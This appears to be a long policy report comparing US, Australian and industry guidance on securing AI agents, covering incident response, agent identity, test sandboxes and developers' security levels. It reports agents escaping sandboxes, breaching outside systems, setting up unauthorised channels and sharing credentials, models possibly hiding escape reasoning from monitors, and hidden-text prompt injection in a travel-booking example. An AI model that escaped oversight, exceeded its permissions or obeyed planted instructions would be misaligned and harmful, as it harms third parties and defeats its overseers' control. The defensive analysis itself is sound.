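Under Practice 5, the organisation should preserve, as far as an investigation requires, the model's weights and training checkpoints (copies saved during training), the test environment, and the sandbox and network logs. It should also keep rejected actions and tool calls, which can show what an agent tried before it found a way out. The logs should be time-stamped, resistant to tampering and complete enough to reconstruct the agent's steps and reasoning.

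Investigators seldom need a copy of everything an intruder was running, but they may need one when an AI system is involved, because the system can behave differently under similar conditions. Executive Gov reports that this makes an incident difficult to reproduce. The saved prompts and tool records may contain sensitive information. The National Law Review advises companies to reconcile keeping them with their privacy obligations and deletion schedules before an incident happens.

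Under Practice 6, which covers shutdown, the organisation should automatically stop the affected runs, pause similar agents and check whether they were involved or their controls failed in the same way. It should then revoke the credentials the agents accessed, rebuild compromised environments, and remove backdoors and hidden communication channels.

The agencies advise that shutdown policies cover control failures, monitor outages and tampering as well as unintended activity. An operator could therefore stop an agent that had done nothing wrong because its monitor had crashed. This is sensible for a dangerous test, but it makes a reliable monitor more valuable, since each crash could lose hours of work. The agencies ask for rapid action but don't specify a time, whereas OpenAI has a 30-minute rule.

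### Recover: practice 7

Before agents resume work, the organisation should rebuild the environment from verified copies of the weights, harness code, container images and tool settings. It should patch or report the vulnerabilities that the agents exploited. It should then confirm that the monitors, logs, egress allowlist, shutdown mechanisms and permission limits all work.

The agencies also want evidence that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example from replaying the agent's recorded steps against them. The organisation then documents the decision to restart and the remaining risk, and prepares a report on what happened.

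A replay would have given OpenAI only limited protection in July, because the agents' second escape used a different flaw from the first. The broader advice to expect agents to find vulnerabilities frequently would have helped more, because it gives an operator a reason to remove the mirror altogether.

Incidents during training need extra care because the model may learn from them. The agencies call for "training-safe recovery", which should neither reinforce the behaviour that led to the incident nor make future misbehaviour harder to detect. If a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions escaping, the model might learn not to escape, or it might only learn to stop mentioning it. The second outcome would make the problem worse and weaken monitoring of the model's reasoning.

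### Report: practices 8, 9 and 10

Reporting should continue throughout an incident. Under practice 8, an organisation notifies everyone whose systems its agents compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not the final target. It also gives their responders timelines and transcripts and shares lessons with the developers, testers and infrastructure companies it works with.

Under Practice 9, an organisation that has met its legal duties can voluntarily tell CAISSI and NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center about control incidents and near-misses. These reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, and on any system it compromised. Practice 10 recommends telling the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

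Nobody knows how many reports there would be. The Mitiga executive counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents that four developers disclosed between July and October, and thinks the true number is probably more than 80. Johnson reports that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of sandbox escapes may have occurred over the summer. The two estimates are of different things, but the gap between them is a good reason to collect reports of near-misses.

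About half of the incidents in the Mitiga executive's account affected an outside party. None of these victims was training or evaluating the agent involved, so the guidance isn't addressed to them. The executive therefore argues that the agencies wrote a plan for laboratories and left out the people laboratories harm. Mitiga has a commercial interest in publicizing these risks, but the executive is right about whom the guidance addresses.

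Practice 8 and the channel for reports from outsiders in practice 2 are partial answers. Victims can also use SP 800-61, because from their side the event is usually an ordinary intrusion. The executive accepts this and advises victims to report the event as an ordinary intrusion.

Timing is a more serious gap, because a victim's logs could be deleted before it learns that it needs them. The executive says companies typically keep logs for 90 days, but OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents' breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm Gemini's intrusions. The laboratory also can't do all the cleanup, because it can revoke only the credentials it controls, and the victim has to revoke tokens and permissions in its own systems.

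### Australia's guidance for test environments

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November 2026. Two weeks earlier, ASD's annual threat report had named the unintended actions of AI agents and model testing as sources of new threats, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*.

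ASD's guidance is narrower than the American practices. It covers tests of a model's cyber abilities and tests of agents that an organisation wants to use in cyber defence. It focuses on tests where the agent can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or where testers have reduced the model's safeguards. A long test of an agent's skill at office work might therefore interest the American agencies but fall outside the Australian guidance.

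ASD places most of the duties on the "AI testing harness", its term for the controls, tools, monitoring, workflows and supporting infrastructure that testers use to manage, constrain, observe and evaluate an agent. This is much broader than the harness that runs a model's tool calls, and includes most of the test runtime. The breadth is useful because a package mirror, for example, counts as supporting infrastructure, so the team responsible for the harness would also be responsible for the mirror.

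ASD also warns against relying solely on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards to manage risk. The American agencies also ask for clear instructions, but alongside network and access controls. Anthropic's reruns of Mythos 5 support the warning, and built-in safeguards give no protection in tests where testers have switched them off.

| | US key practices | ASD guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Training and evaluation of highly capable agents on long tasks | Tests of cyber ability or for use in cyber defence |
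| Main readers | Organisations that train or evaluate these agents | Senior leaders who authorise and manage tests |
| Agents in production | May also apply | Excluded |
| Before a run | Structured risk assessment and approval by senior leaders | Threat modelling of how agents could misuse tools, permissions or network access |
| Access | Least privilege, a strict allowlist and a monitored gateway | Limited permissions and short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly |
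| Prompts | Clear scope and limits, alongside technical controls | Not enough alone, and neither are model safeguards |
| Stopping a run | Automatic shutdown of affected runs and a pause for similar agents | Tested emergency shutdown, with operators able to isolate systems |
| Afterwards | Verified containment before restart, and reports to those affected | Repair of vulnerabilities, and lessons applied to later tests |

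ASD excludes production systems from this guidance because another of its publications, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, covers the risks of deploying and operating agents. An organisation that tests a cyber defence agent and then deploys it therefore has to switch from this guidance to the other publication.

### The planned revision of SP 800-61

The October practices build on SP 800-61, which NIST is also planning to change. The previous edition, from 2012, treated incident response as a separate job for a separate team, which could usually finish within a day or two. Nelson and colleagues replaced it in April 2025 because incidents had become frequent and recovery often took weeks or months. They made response part of an organisation's everyday risk management and left out detailed instructions, which they thought would go out of date too quickly.

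The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for AI to become part of existing incident response doctrine. Raunak and Cihon (2026) noted this at a NIST workshop on 14 May, in *AI Incident Management*. The workshop led to a report, IR 8621, which NIST announced on 2 November in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions.

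Participants wanted telemetry, or automatically collected data, on an agent's reasoning. They also discussed containment based on an agent's permissions. They called for better management of the accounts and credentials that agents use, and the report stresses the need for detailed records of identities. These points partly address the Mitiga executive's objection, but they are workshop findings and don't add an identity layer to practice 3.

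MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a Part A of SP 800-61 for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible Part B for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. An escape like the one in July could fall under both, so responders would need to know how the two parts relate. NIST may also update SP 800-92, its guide to managing logs, to cover evidence from AI systems. NIST has set no deadlines for these changes.

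Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) also considers SP 800-61 inadequate for AI systems whose reasons for acting nobody can observe or whose behaviour nobody can control. It adds that responders who can't tell how far an incident extends may shut down far more than they need to, a risk that the American practices could make worse. Unnecessary shutdowns are a minor problem in a laboratory, but they could be serious in a hospital that depends on the same model.

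### Guidance without obligations

The ten practices are voluntary, and the agencies don't define how capable an agent must be before the practices apply. They also let each company decide when an event is significant. A developer could therefore adopt all ten practices and still set its alarm thresholds so high that it seldom had to report anything.

In their defence, the agencies argue that methods are changing quickly and that they expect new technical solutions to alter how organisations carry out the practices. This is a good reason not to prescribe a particular type of sandbox, but a weaker one for leaving out a deadline for notifying victims, because such a deadline doesn't depend on the technology.

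Australia plans to go further. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes a government announcement of 10 November, two days before ASD published its guidance. Frontier AI companies operating in Australia would have to maintain security controls during development and deployment, allow independent evaluation and report incidents to the government quickly. A new regulator would enforce these duties with significant penalties. But the government has not published draft legislation or defined which companies and models the rules would cover, so the plan also lacks thresholds for now.

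## Which standards cover agents in everyday use?

The main government guidance on agents that organisations use in their daily work is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the cyber agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies published it in May 2026, before the summer's incidents came to light. It is for organisations that develop, sell or operate agents based on large language models. The guidance covers agents that follow an attacker's hidden instructions, which the October definition of a control incident does not cover.

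The agencies sort the risks into five categories:

- Privilege risks come from giving an agent too much access. In the agencies' example, a procurement agent can use the finance system, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in its workflow can then approve payments, and the logs show only a trusted agent at work.
- Design and configuration risks come from poor set-up, such as checking an agent's permissions when it starts and never again.
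- Behaviour risks include harmful shortcuts. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates to avoid restarts.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools. One agent may invent a fact that others then accept as true.
- Accountability risks arise when several agents contribute to a decision and nobody can establish which of them caused an error.

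The categories overlap. One of the agencies' examples of a behaviour risk is an agent that installs software updates. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs. But the agent is only following an instruction. It has write access to the logs, and no system checks whether the insider is authorised to order their deletion, so better access control would prevent the damage regardless of the model's judgement.

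### What the five countries recommend

The agencies' broadest advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them unrestricted access. They suggest that an organisation first consider whether it could simplify or drop a repetitive task instead of automating it. If it does deploy an agent, it should give the agent little access and autonomy at first, and extend both as it learns how the agent behaves.

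The more specific recommendations mostly concern access. Each agent should have its own identity, backed by its own cryptographic keys, and appear in a register. Systems should refuse any agent or key that isn't in the register, and check every request against a central policy. Credentials should expire when the job is complete. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to the logs. People should approve high-impact actions in advance. The system's designer or operator should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decided this itself could avoid being checked.

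The agencies advise organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, including zero trust, because AI systems are software that runs on ordinary computers and networks. Organisations then don't need a separate security programme for agents. However, the agencies concede that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents, and that the relevant standards are immature.

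An assessor could test several of these recommendations, for example by presenting an unregistered key or having an agent try to alter a log. Others are only advice. The agencies want agents to consider how much to trust each data source, but they don't specify a test. They also don't say what counts as a low-risk task, so their most important restriction depends on each organisation's judgement.

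### Why an agent needs its own identity

If an employee gives an agent her own password, least privilege fails because the agent can reach everything she can. Auditing fails too, because, as FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out, a log may record that an employee's account opened a system, but not whether the employee or the agent was using it.

A credential that several agents share, like the one in OpenAI's research environment, causes similar problems. It has to grant enough access for the agent that needs the most, and the logs don't show which agent acted.

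NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* describes credential sharing as common among employees and consumers. Many agents also carry fixed keys or bearer tokens, which are easy to pass on because they work for anyone who presents them. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents set up an unauthorised communication channel during the July incident, and that agents shared access information after finding working Hugging Face credentials.

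A newer kind of token works only if the holder also proves they have a secret key, so a copy of the token alone is useless. NIST considers this and other basic protections, such as tokens limited to one service, available now. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

In October, Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, set out ten tenets for NIST with three co-authors. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets together require the following:

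- Every agent has an identity of its own, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it.
- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- People become involved when the stakes rise.
- The system keeps what an agent is permitted to do separate from what the agent decides to try.
- A record that the agent can't alter, and that reveals any tampering, covers its actions.

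Keeping permissions outside a model's control is particularly important when the model may try to get around its limits. The model can attempt any action, but separate software decides whether to grant access. An attacker who manipulates the model into making different requests therefore can't expand its permissions.

The tenets are meant to work together. One threat they address is the "confused deputy", a program that someone with little access tricks into using its greater access for them. Biometric Update reports that preventing this requires combining clear delegation, least privilege, policy separation and deterministic access decisions.

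The tenets are design goals, not yet a standard that a product can pass. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten, and it plans demonstrations and a practice guide with example implementations. An assessor could already check whether a revoked credential stops working, but the operator would have to decide how quickly it should stop.

Existing identity systems may also need substantial changes. The Kantara Initiative, which works on digital identity, tried to extend its risk framework from people to agents and found that agents needed a separate one. An agent may exist for only a few seconds, and an operator can copy it many times. Its credentials may still work after it stops running, or its abilities may grow while its permissions stay the same.

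Ryan Galluzzo of NIST says more people favour adapting existing standards than replacing them, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Either approach would still need a way to identify agents and record who authorised them.

### An agent that books travel

Suppose an employee asks her company's agent to book a flight and a hotel for a conference, for no more than €1,200. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of the company KloudStax, recommends giving every agent its own identity. When it does a task for one person, its requests should also carry that person's identity. The agent can then do only what both of them may do:

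permitted actions = actions the agent may take ∩ actions the employee may take

The employee may read her own calendar and payslips and book economy flights. The agent may read any employee's calendar and book any class of seat. When the agent works for her, it can read her calendar and book her an economy flight. It can't open her payslips, because it has no permission to read payslips, and it can't book her a business-class seat as it could for a director, because she may only book economy.

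The company's identity service issues a separate short-lived credential for each part of the job. The table shows one reasonable arrangement, with example time limits.

| Step | Credential | Lifetime | Approval | Record outside the agent's reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the calendar | Read-only access to one calendar | 5 minutes | None | Calendar service: both identities and the entries read |
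| Search | Search-only access to the booking service | 1 hour | None | Proxy: every request, including refused ones |
| Hold a free, cancellable reservation | Permission to reserve up to €1,200 | 1 hour | None | Booking service: the reservation and its terms |
| Pay | Single-use permission for one seller and amount | 5 minutes after approval | The employee, or her manager if the price exceeds the limit | Payment service: the amount, the seller, the approver and the terms shown |

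A proxy keeps the credentials away from the agent, as in Anthropic's hosted agent service. Thakker warns that a proxy can make matters worse if it attaches credentials to any request the agent makes, because a hijacked agent can then use them anywhere. The proxy therefore needs an allowlist and a separate machine, since a vault on the agent's machine only moves the secret to another place on that machine. If the agent holds a short-lived token, the operator should make sure it doesn't also hold a refresh token, which can be exchanged for new ones.

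The agent has no means of payment until the employee approves the purchase. The payment service should provide the approval screen, because the agent could mistakenly describe a non-refundable room as refundable. At the conference where Galluzzo spoke, the identity company iProov raised the concern that an agent may prove it authenticated with a valid passkey without proving that its user intended a particular transaction. Having the employee approve the exact purchase also addresses this concern.

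If the employee later disputes the booking, the company should rely on the records of the calendar, booking and payment services. The Mitiga executive, writing in TechRadar, advises treating an agent's account of its own actions as a claim, not evidence. When a vendor hosts the agent, the vendor has the record of the agent's steps and the customer has its own system logs, so an investigation may need both.

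Suppose a hotel's web page contains hidden instructions for the agent to email the traveller's passport number to a stranger. The agent has no permission to send email, and the proxy blocks unknown destinations. Hidden text that praises an overpriced hotel is harder to stop. The agent could choose that hotel while staying within budget and using valid credentials, and every log entry would look normal. The employee might notice if the approval screen also showed cheaper options, but identity controls can't ensure that an agent makes a good choice.

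### What Australia added to its security manual

Australia's Information Security Manual contains some of the most specific controls for agents. Like SP 800-53, it is a catalogue from which organisations choose controls according to their risks. IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence* describes how earlier editions introduced AI. In March 2026, the manual made boards or executive committees accountable for keeping AI secure and under human supervision. In June, it extended its software development controls to AI, so coding agents must now follow the same rules on threat modelling, testing and traceability as human programmers. Another June control bars developers from tasks for which they lack the security skills, but the manual doesn't explain how to assess those skills in an agent.

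The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) contains the additions most relevant to the runtime:

- ISM-2133 gives each agent a unique identity, separate from staff accounts and other agents.
- ISM-2134 and ISM-2135 call for a register of agents that lists each one's owner, purpose, credentials, tools, permissions and accessible data.
- ISM-2141 prefers short-lived credentials to permanent ones, and ISM-2143 forbids applications and workloads to share them.
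- ISM-2113 requires human approval before an AI application takes a sensitive or high-impact action.
- ISM-2156 limits an agent to the tools and permissions it needs, and ISM-2157 limits each tool call to what both the user and the agent may do.
- ISM-2158 treats outside content as untrusted and prevents it from overriding instructions or access rules.
- ISM-2159 requires a central log of tool calls, external requests and outputs.

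ASD also changed "users" to "human users" in 37 existing controls, so agents don't count as users in those controls. Its new controls set the requirements for agents instead. An operator applying SP 800-53 has to decide whether an agent is a user.

An assessor could test most of the September additions, for example by comparing the register with the agents actually running, or by having an agent try to use a tool its user isn't allowed to use and then looking for the attempt in the log. Some terms, such as "short-lived" and "high-impact", would still need definitions. ISM-2158 is harder to verify because a test can show that a hidden instruction overrides the agent's rules, but even a thousand passed tests can't prove that no hidden instruction will.

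Two controls may also conflict. ISM-2123, from June, requires that a chat's prompts and outputs be securely deleted when someone removes the chat from an AI application. ISM-2159 requires the organisation to log an agent's outputs in enough detail for an investigation. An organisation that uses both has to decide which records to keep when an employee deletes the conversation that led to a disputed booking.

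ASD words the manual's new AI controls as recommendations. IDM also notes that they fall outside the Essential Eight, Australia's baseline of security measures. A company can therefore meet that baseline without any of the new controls.

### Industry practices, research principles and the OWASP list

The Frontier Model Forum gives advice for four layers: the model, the surrounding system, the harness and the tools. Developers can train the model to prioritize its operator's instructions over those in a web page. The system can restrict access to files and outbound network traffic. The harness can inspect the agent's reasoning and refuse to open web addresses that aren't already publicly indexed, since an attacker may use a custom address to carry stolen data. Developers can also offer a directory of vetted tools and test other tools in a sandbox before giving them real data.

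The Forum also describes what some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can use the three together to steal data, so one proposal is to forbid any agent from having all three. The travel agent needs them all, because it has access to the traveller's identity, reads hotels' pages and sends bookings. The company could divide the job between two agents. One would search the web without access to the traveller's identity, and the other would make the booking from a short list of prices and dates without reading any web page.

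CaMeL, a design that the Forum cites, turns the user's request into a program in a restricted language, and the software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from. Text on a hotel's page is treated as data, so it can't silently add a command to send the passport number elsewhere. The page could still contain a false description of the hotel.

An assessor could check a system for the trifecta, or test one built on CaMeL by attacking it. But the Forum's brief describes emerging practices and sets no requirements, so an assessor couldn't judge a company's compliance with it.

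Researchers, companies and government bodies from 13 countries contributed to a broader set of principles. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, led the writing, and a companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents. Six concern access, identity, audit, testing before deployment, resistance to attack and systems of several agents. The other four apply most directly while an agent is running:

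- Runtime assurance means continuously comparing the agent's behaviour with a baseline and restricting the agent if it deviates.
- Interruptibility means being able to stop a task, a session or the whole system through a mechanism that the agent can't tamper with, and to reverse important actions.
- Legibility means that people can follow the agent's steps and reasoning.
- Human oversight means that people review high-stakes or irreversible actions in a way that preserves their ability to judge them.

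Interruptibility is the easiest to test. An assessor can stop the travel agent halfway through a reservation, check that it makes no further requests and cancel the reservation. A non-refundable payment can't be reversed, so the agent needs approval before making one. Runtime assurance is harder to test because agents rarely have a stable baseline. The principles are advice, and Casper and Mindermann describe the supporting practices as unevenly developed, especially for systems of several agents.

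The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a security community known for its lists of common software risks, publishes a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*. The five countries' agencies include it among their recommended resources. An organisation can use the list to check whether it has overlooked a familiar risk, but the list doesn't set requirements that a product can pass. OWASP's separate guide to agent threats is easier to test against. According to Casper and Mindermann, it recommends checking access to a tool before each use, limiting the rate of tool calls and detecting attempts to get round least privilege. An assessor could test all three measures with an agent instructed to misbehave.

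NIST's planned overlays for agents could eventually turn more of this advice into specific controls.

### Who is responsible?

Most of these texts assume an organisation is in charge of the agent. The five countries' agencies divide their recommendations among developers, vendors and operators. The companion report assigns duties to model developers, agent developers, deployers and cloud platforms. For the travel agent, the model developer would document the model and report major changes, and the agent developer would build the checks on tool use. The employer would set the spending limit and approval rules, and the cloud platform would provide the isolated environment.

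Companies can still leave some responsibilities unassigned. Casper and Mindermann assign isolation to whoever controls the product the user sees. If the agent's developer doesn't control it, the deployer and the cloud platform are responsible instead. A contract would have to specify which of the two configures the network, since each might reasonably expect the other to do it. The companion report also asks organisations to decide what happens to an agent's credentials when it keeps working after the user's session ends.

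The Frontier Model Forum gives a larger role to users, who choose what to use an agent for and which permissions to grant. The Forum wants them to receive enough information to make these choices safely. It is reasonable to expect a security engineer to do so, but a person booking a holiday is unlikely to know what an agent could do with access to her mailbox.

Australia's manual partly avoids this problem by having an administrator decide. ISM-2137 prevents staff from granting outside applications access to their accounts through OAuth, a common system for delegating access. But a private customer has no administrator and may give the agent her password, in which case the travel company may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, is exploring agent credentials tied to the user, but the work is at an early stage.

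The law doesn't fully settle who is responsible for a bad purchase either. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer quoted by Biometric Update, says that legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from US credit card rules. Laws on acting for someone else also exist, but they were written for human representatives such as estate agents. European product rules place some duties on manufacturers, but a travel company can't use them to determine whether a customer authorised a particular ticket.

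### Agents on the user's own machine

Many of these arrangements fail when an agent runs on a personal computer under the owner's account. If the browser is already signed in to a travel site with a saved card, the agent can make a booking without a credential of its own, and the site will record the owner as the buyer. Because the agent has the owner's permissions, it may also be able to read the owner's other files and alter its own log.

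NIST warns that local agents are hard to include in a central register and often rely on permanent credentials stored in files. An employee who runs such an agent at work under her own account would breach ISM-2133. Her employer might never find out, since the agent wouldn't appear in the register.

Open-source agents make responsibility harder to assign, because the user may be the only deployer and then takes on duties that the companion report gives to companies, such as isolating the agent and managing its credentials. The report cites Huawei Cloud's warning that an attacker who compromises OpenClaw running directly on the host gains full control of the machine. Anthropic's instructions for its computer-use tool recommend a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges.

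NIST expects local agents to remain common, and recommends a secured harness and possibly a sandbox. The user could also create a separate account for the agent and send its log to another machine. But this takes some effort, and makes the agent less convenient because it needs permission to use the user's files or browser sessions. Safer defaults from the developer would probably help more people than instructions would.

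### How much security can users tolerate?

Short-lived permissions work well for a single booking but poorly for a job that takes weeks. If the employee asks the agent to watch for a cheaper fare until June, a credential that lasts an hour will expire long before then. The Frontier Model Forum notes that granting permission for each task and then revoking it makes recurring tasks harder, even though handling such tasks is one of the main benefits of agents. The company could let the agent search for as long as needed but give it permission to pay only when it finds a cheaper fare.

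Approvals have a similar drawback. The five countries' agencies give network egress as an example of an action that may need human approval. If every connection needed approval, an agent comparing 50 hotel pages could interrupt the employee 50 times. An allowlist would provide much of the protection without the interruptions.

Too many requests can also make the employee less careful, as happened with Claude Code's users. NIST compares the problem to attacks in which criminals keep sending someone login prompts until the person approves one. The Forum warns that approvals that people click through can create an illusion of oversight.

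An agent may ask the user for information as well as permission, which creates another danger. NIST points out that the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, includes a feature for asking the user questions. The protocol warns against using this feature to request sensitive information, but a user who is used to answering the agent might still type in her password.

NIST mentions approved plans as one way to reduce approval requests. The employee could approve the search, the reservation and the spending limit together at the start, and the agent would ask again only before paying or departing from the plan. Software outside the agent would still have to enforce the plan, because the agent might read a malicious page after getting approval.

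An operator could test whether the remaining approvals work by occasionally inserting a request with an obvious mistake, such as a flight on the wrong date, and counting how many employees refuse it. If most approve it, the company shouldn't count their approval as a safeguard.

A company that took the five countries' advice literally might decide that payment isn't a low-risk task. Its agent could still find the flight and fill in the form, leaving the employee to check the details and pay. Her part would take about a minute and remove most of the financial risk.

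## Do developers' own security levels cover the runtime?

Frontier developers also publish security rules for themselves, which usually become stricter as models become more capable. The best-known scale for such rules comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which the research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government. The scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the strongest attacker it should stop.

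The scale covers only the theft or copying of a model's weights, but an agent can do a lot of harm without moving its weights. OpenAI's agents, for example, did not need to move theirs to break into Hugging Face.

### RAND's five levels

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Least privilege, multifactor login, access logs, regular updates |
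| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, tracking of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through narrow software interfaces, approval by several people, decoys, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking groups | Isolated weight storage, a hardware limit on output, confidential computing, four independent layers |
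| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely separate network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect data while a processor is working on it, even from other software on the same machine.

RAND chose the measures by listing 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in, and asking the specialists how feasible each was for each group of attackers. The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

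The levels apply inside the laboratory. RAND considered training, research on large trained models and internal use, as well as public services and copies that customers run themselves. A developer that follows the scale therefore can't exempt its test cluster just because the model there is unreleased. But RAND excluded misuse of a model through its permitted interfaces, and it describes the lists as benchmarks, not as a complete standard that a company can comply with.

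The attacker that RAND describes at SL3 resembles a capable agent. Defenders at this level should assume that attackers have unexpected access because they are insiders, know of unpublished flaws, or have studied the system for longer than its developers did. In July, OpenAI's agents were already inside and found flaws that nobody had reported. But some of the failures were much more basic. RAND puts least privilege and limits on shared accounts at SL1, the lowest level, and the credential that many of OpenAI's workloads shared would arguably have fallen short of it.

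### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from frontier developers, is trying to turn the highest security level, SL5, into a usable standard. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (version 0.1), in March 2026. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft covers only the requirements that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised chips.

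The expected attacker is equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a developer close to automating its own AI research, because a rival state would gain the most from stealing a model that can do this.

The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, so it specifies some of the details that the catalogue leaves to each organisation. It prohibits any connection between the SL5 network and outside networks. That network contains smaller "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and the systems that need direct access to them. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave. For SC-7(10), the control against data theft, the draft requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave.

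An agent's experiments would run outside the enclaves, on confined machines with limited privileges elsewhere on the SL5 network. This makes sense for protecting the weights, since nobody has reviewed the code an agent writes, but it means the agent acts outside the strictest barrier, which surrounds the weights.

In July, a separate network would still have kept OpenAI's agents from reaching Hugging Face, though they might have taken over a research cluster inside that network.

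Such a network would slow work down, because every outside package and dataset would have to wait in a staging area for screening. The screening might also miss a sophisticated attack. Thiergart and colleagues concede that nobody can yet reliably detect content designed to manipulate a model.

One of their suggestions for saving bandwidth is to remove a model's written reasoning from its answers before the answers leave the enclave, but this could weaken monitoring. The October guidance recommends monitoring that reasoning, so a developer that did both would need to put the monitor and its logs inside the enclave.

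Thiergart and colleagues describe a misaligned model that sabotages research or copies itself to outside systems as a distinct kind of insider threat. They expect defences against state attackers to cover much of this threat, but the first draft has no measures specifically for it.

### What Anthropic promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, lists what Anthropic plans to do at each capability threshold and, in a separate column, what it thinks the whole industry should do.

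| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help for people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its current protections, called ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| A substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more uses | Security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 |
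| Models with extensive access to sensitive assets that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences | Publish its assessment of the models, its monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that the models won't do so, probably based partly on restricted access, code review and monitoring |
| Models that could replace the company's researchers or double the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security research and central logs of all critical development work | Security roughly in line with SL4, with stronger controls on insiders and models |

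The only outside standard in this table is RAND's, which appears only among the recommendations. Anthropic used to promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would determine the pace of development. That argument is reasonable, but without the promise, Anthropic can remain below SL4 while recommending SL4 to everyone.

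In October 2024, Anthropic proposed a risk-based approach to ASL-3 security aligned with ISO/IEC 27001, along with frameworks such as SLSA, which sets levels of protection against tampering in the software build process. The company also planned to make access to weights temporary and subject to a colleague's approval, and to use fake weights as decoys. In May 2025, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop. This exclusion matters if a capable agent's closest human equivalent is a sophisticated insider.

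The third threshold clearly covers internal use. Anthropic expects it to apply first to models used extensively inside AI companies, where they could influence how their successors are trained and alter the evidence about their own safety. However, it concerns only sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. Breaking into a company's database during a test, as Claude Opus 4.7 did, would normally fall far short of that. None of the four thresholds specifically covers skill at breaking into computers, although this skill most directly determines whether a model can escape its sandbox.

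Anthropic gives more detail about its internal environments in other documents. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes a review before internal deployment and covers sandboxing in training, evaluations and internal use. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that the recent incidents led the company to raise its estimate of the risk that models will tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low".

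Anthropic then made some changes that the policy had not specifically required. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, the company announced on 31 August that it was blocking outbound traffic by default on its computing clusters, reducing the number of human and automated accounts that could access weights or customer data, and moving its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger sandboxes. NIST's moderate baseline already includes blocking traffic by default, so a developer could have adopted that measure years earlier from an ordinary catalogue of security controls.

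### How the other frameworks scored

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta also have safety frameworks. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al.) compared these with Anthropic's and seven others. Its 65 weighted criteria were adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

The assessment rewards commitments that an outsider could check. A good framework would pair a measurable sign of danger, such as a test score, with a measurable level of protection. If a model showed that sign, the developer would have to reach that level of protection or pause. The framework would also describe the safeguards in advance and explain why they should be enough.

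Stelling and colleagues define containment as information security that prevents a model from being stolen or copying itself out. They assess it as part of risk treatment, along with safeguards against misuse and evidence that a model is safe. The median score for risk treatment was 21%. A developer that adopted the best commitment any company had made on each criterion would have scored 54%.

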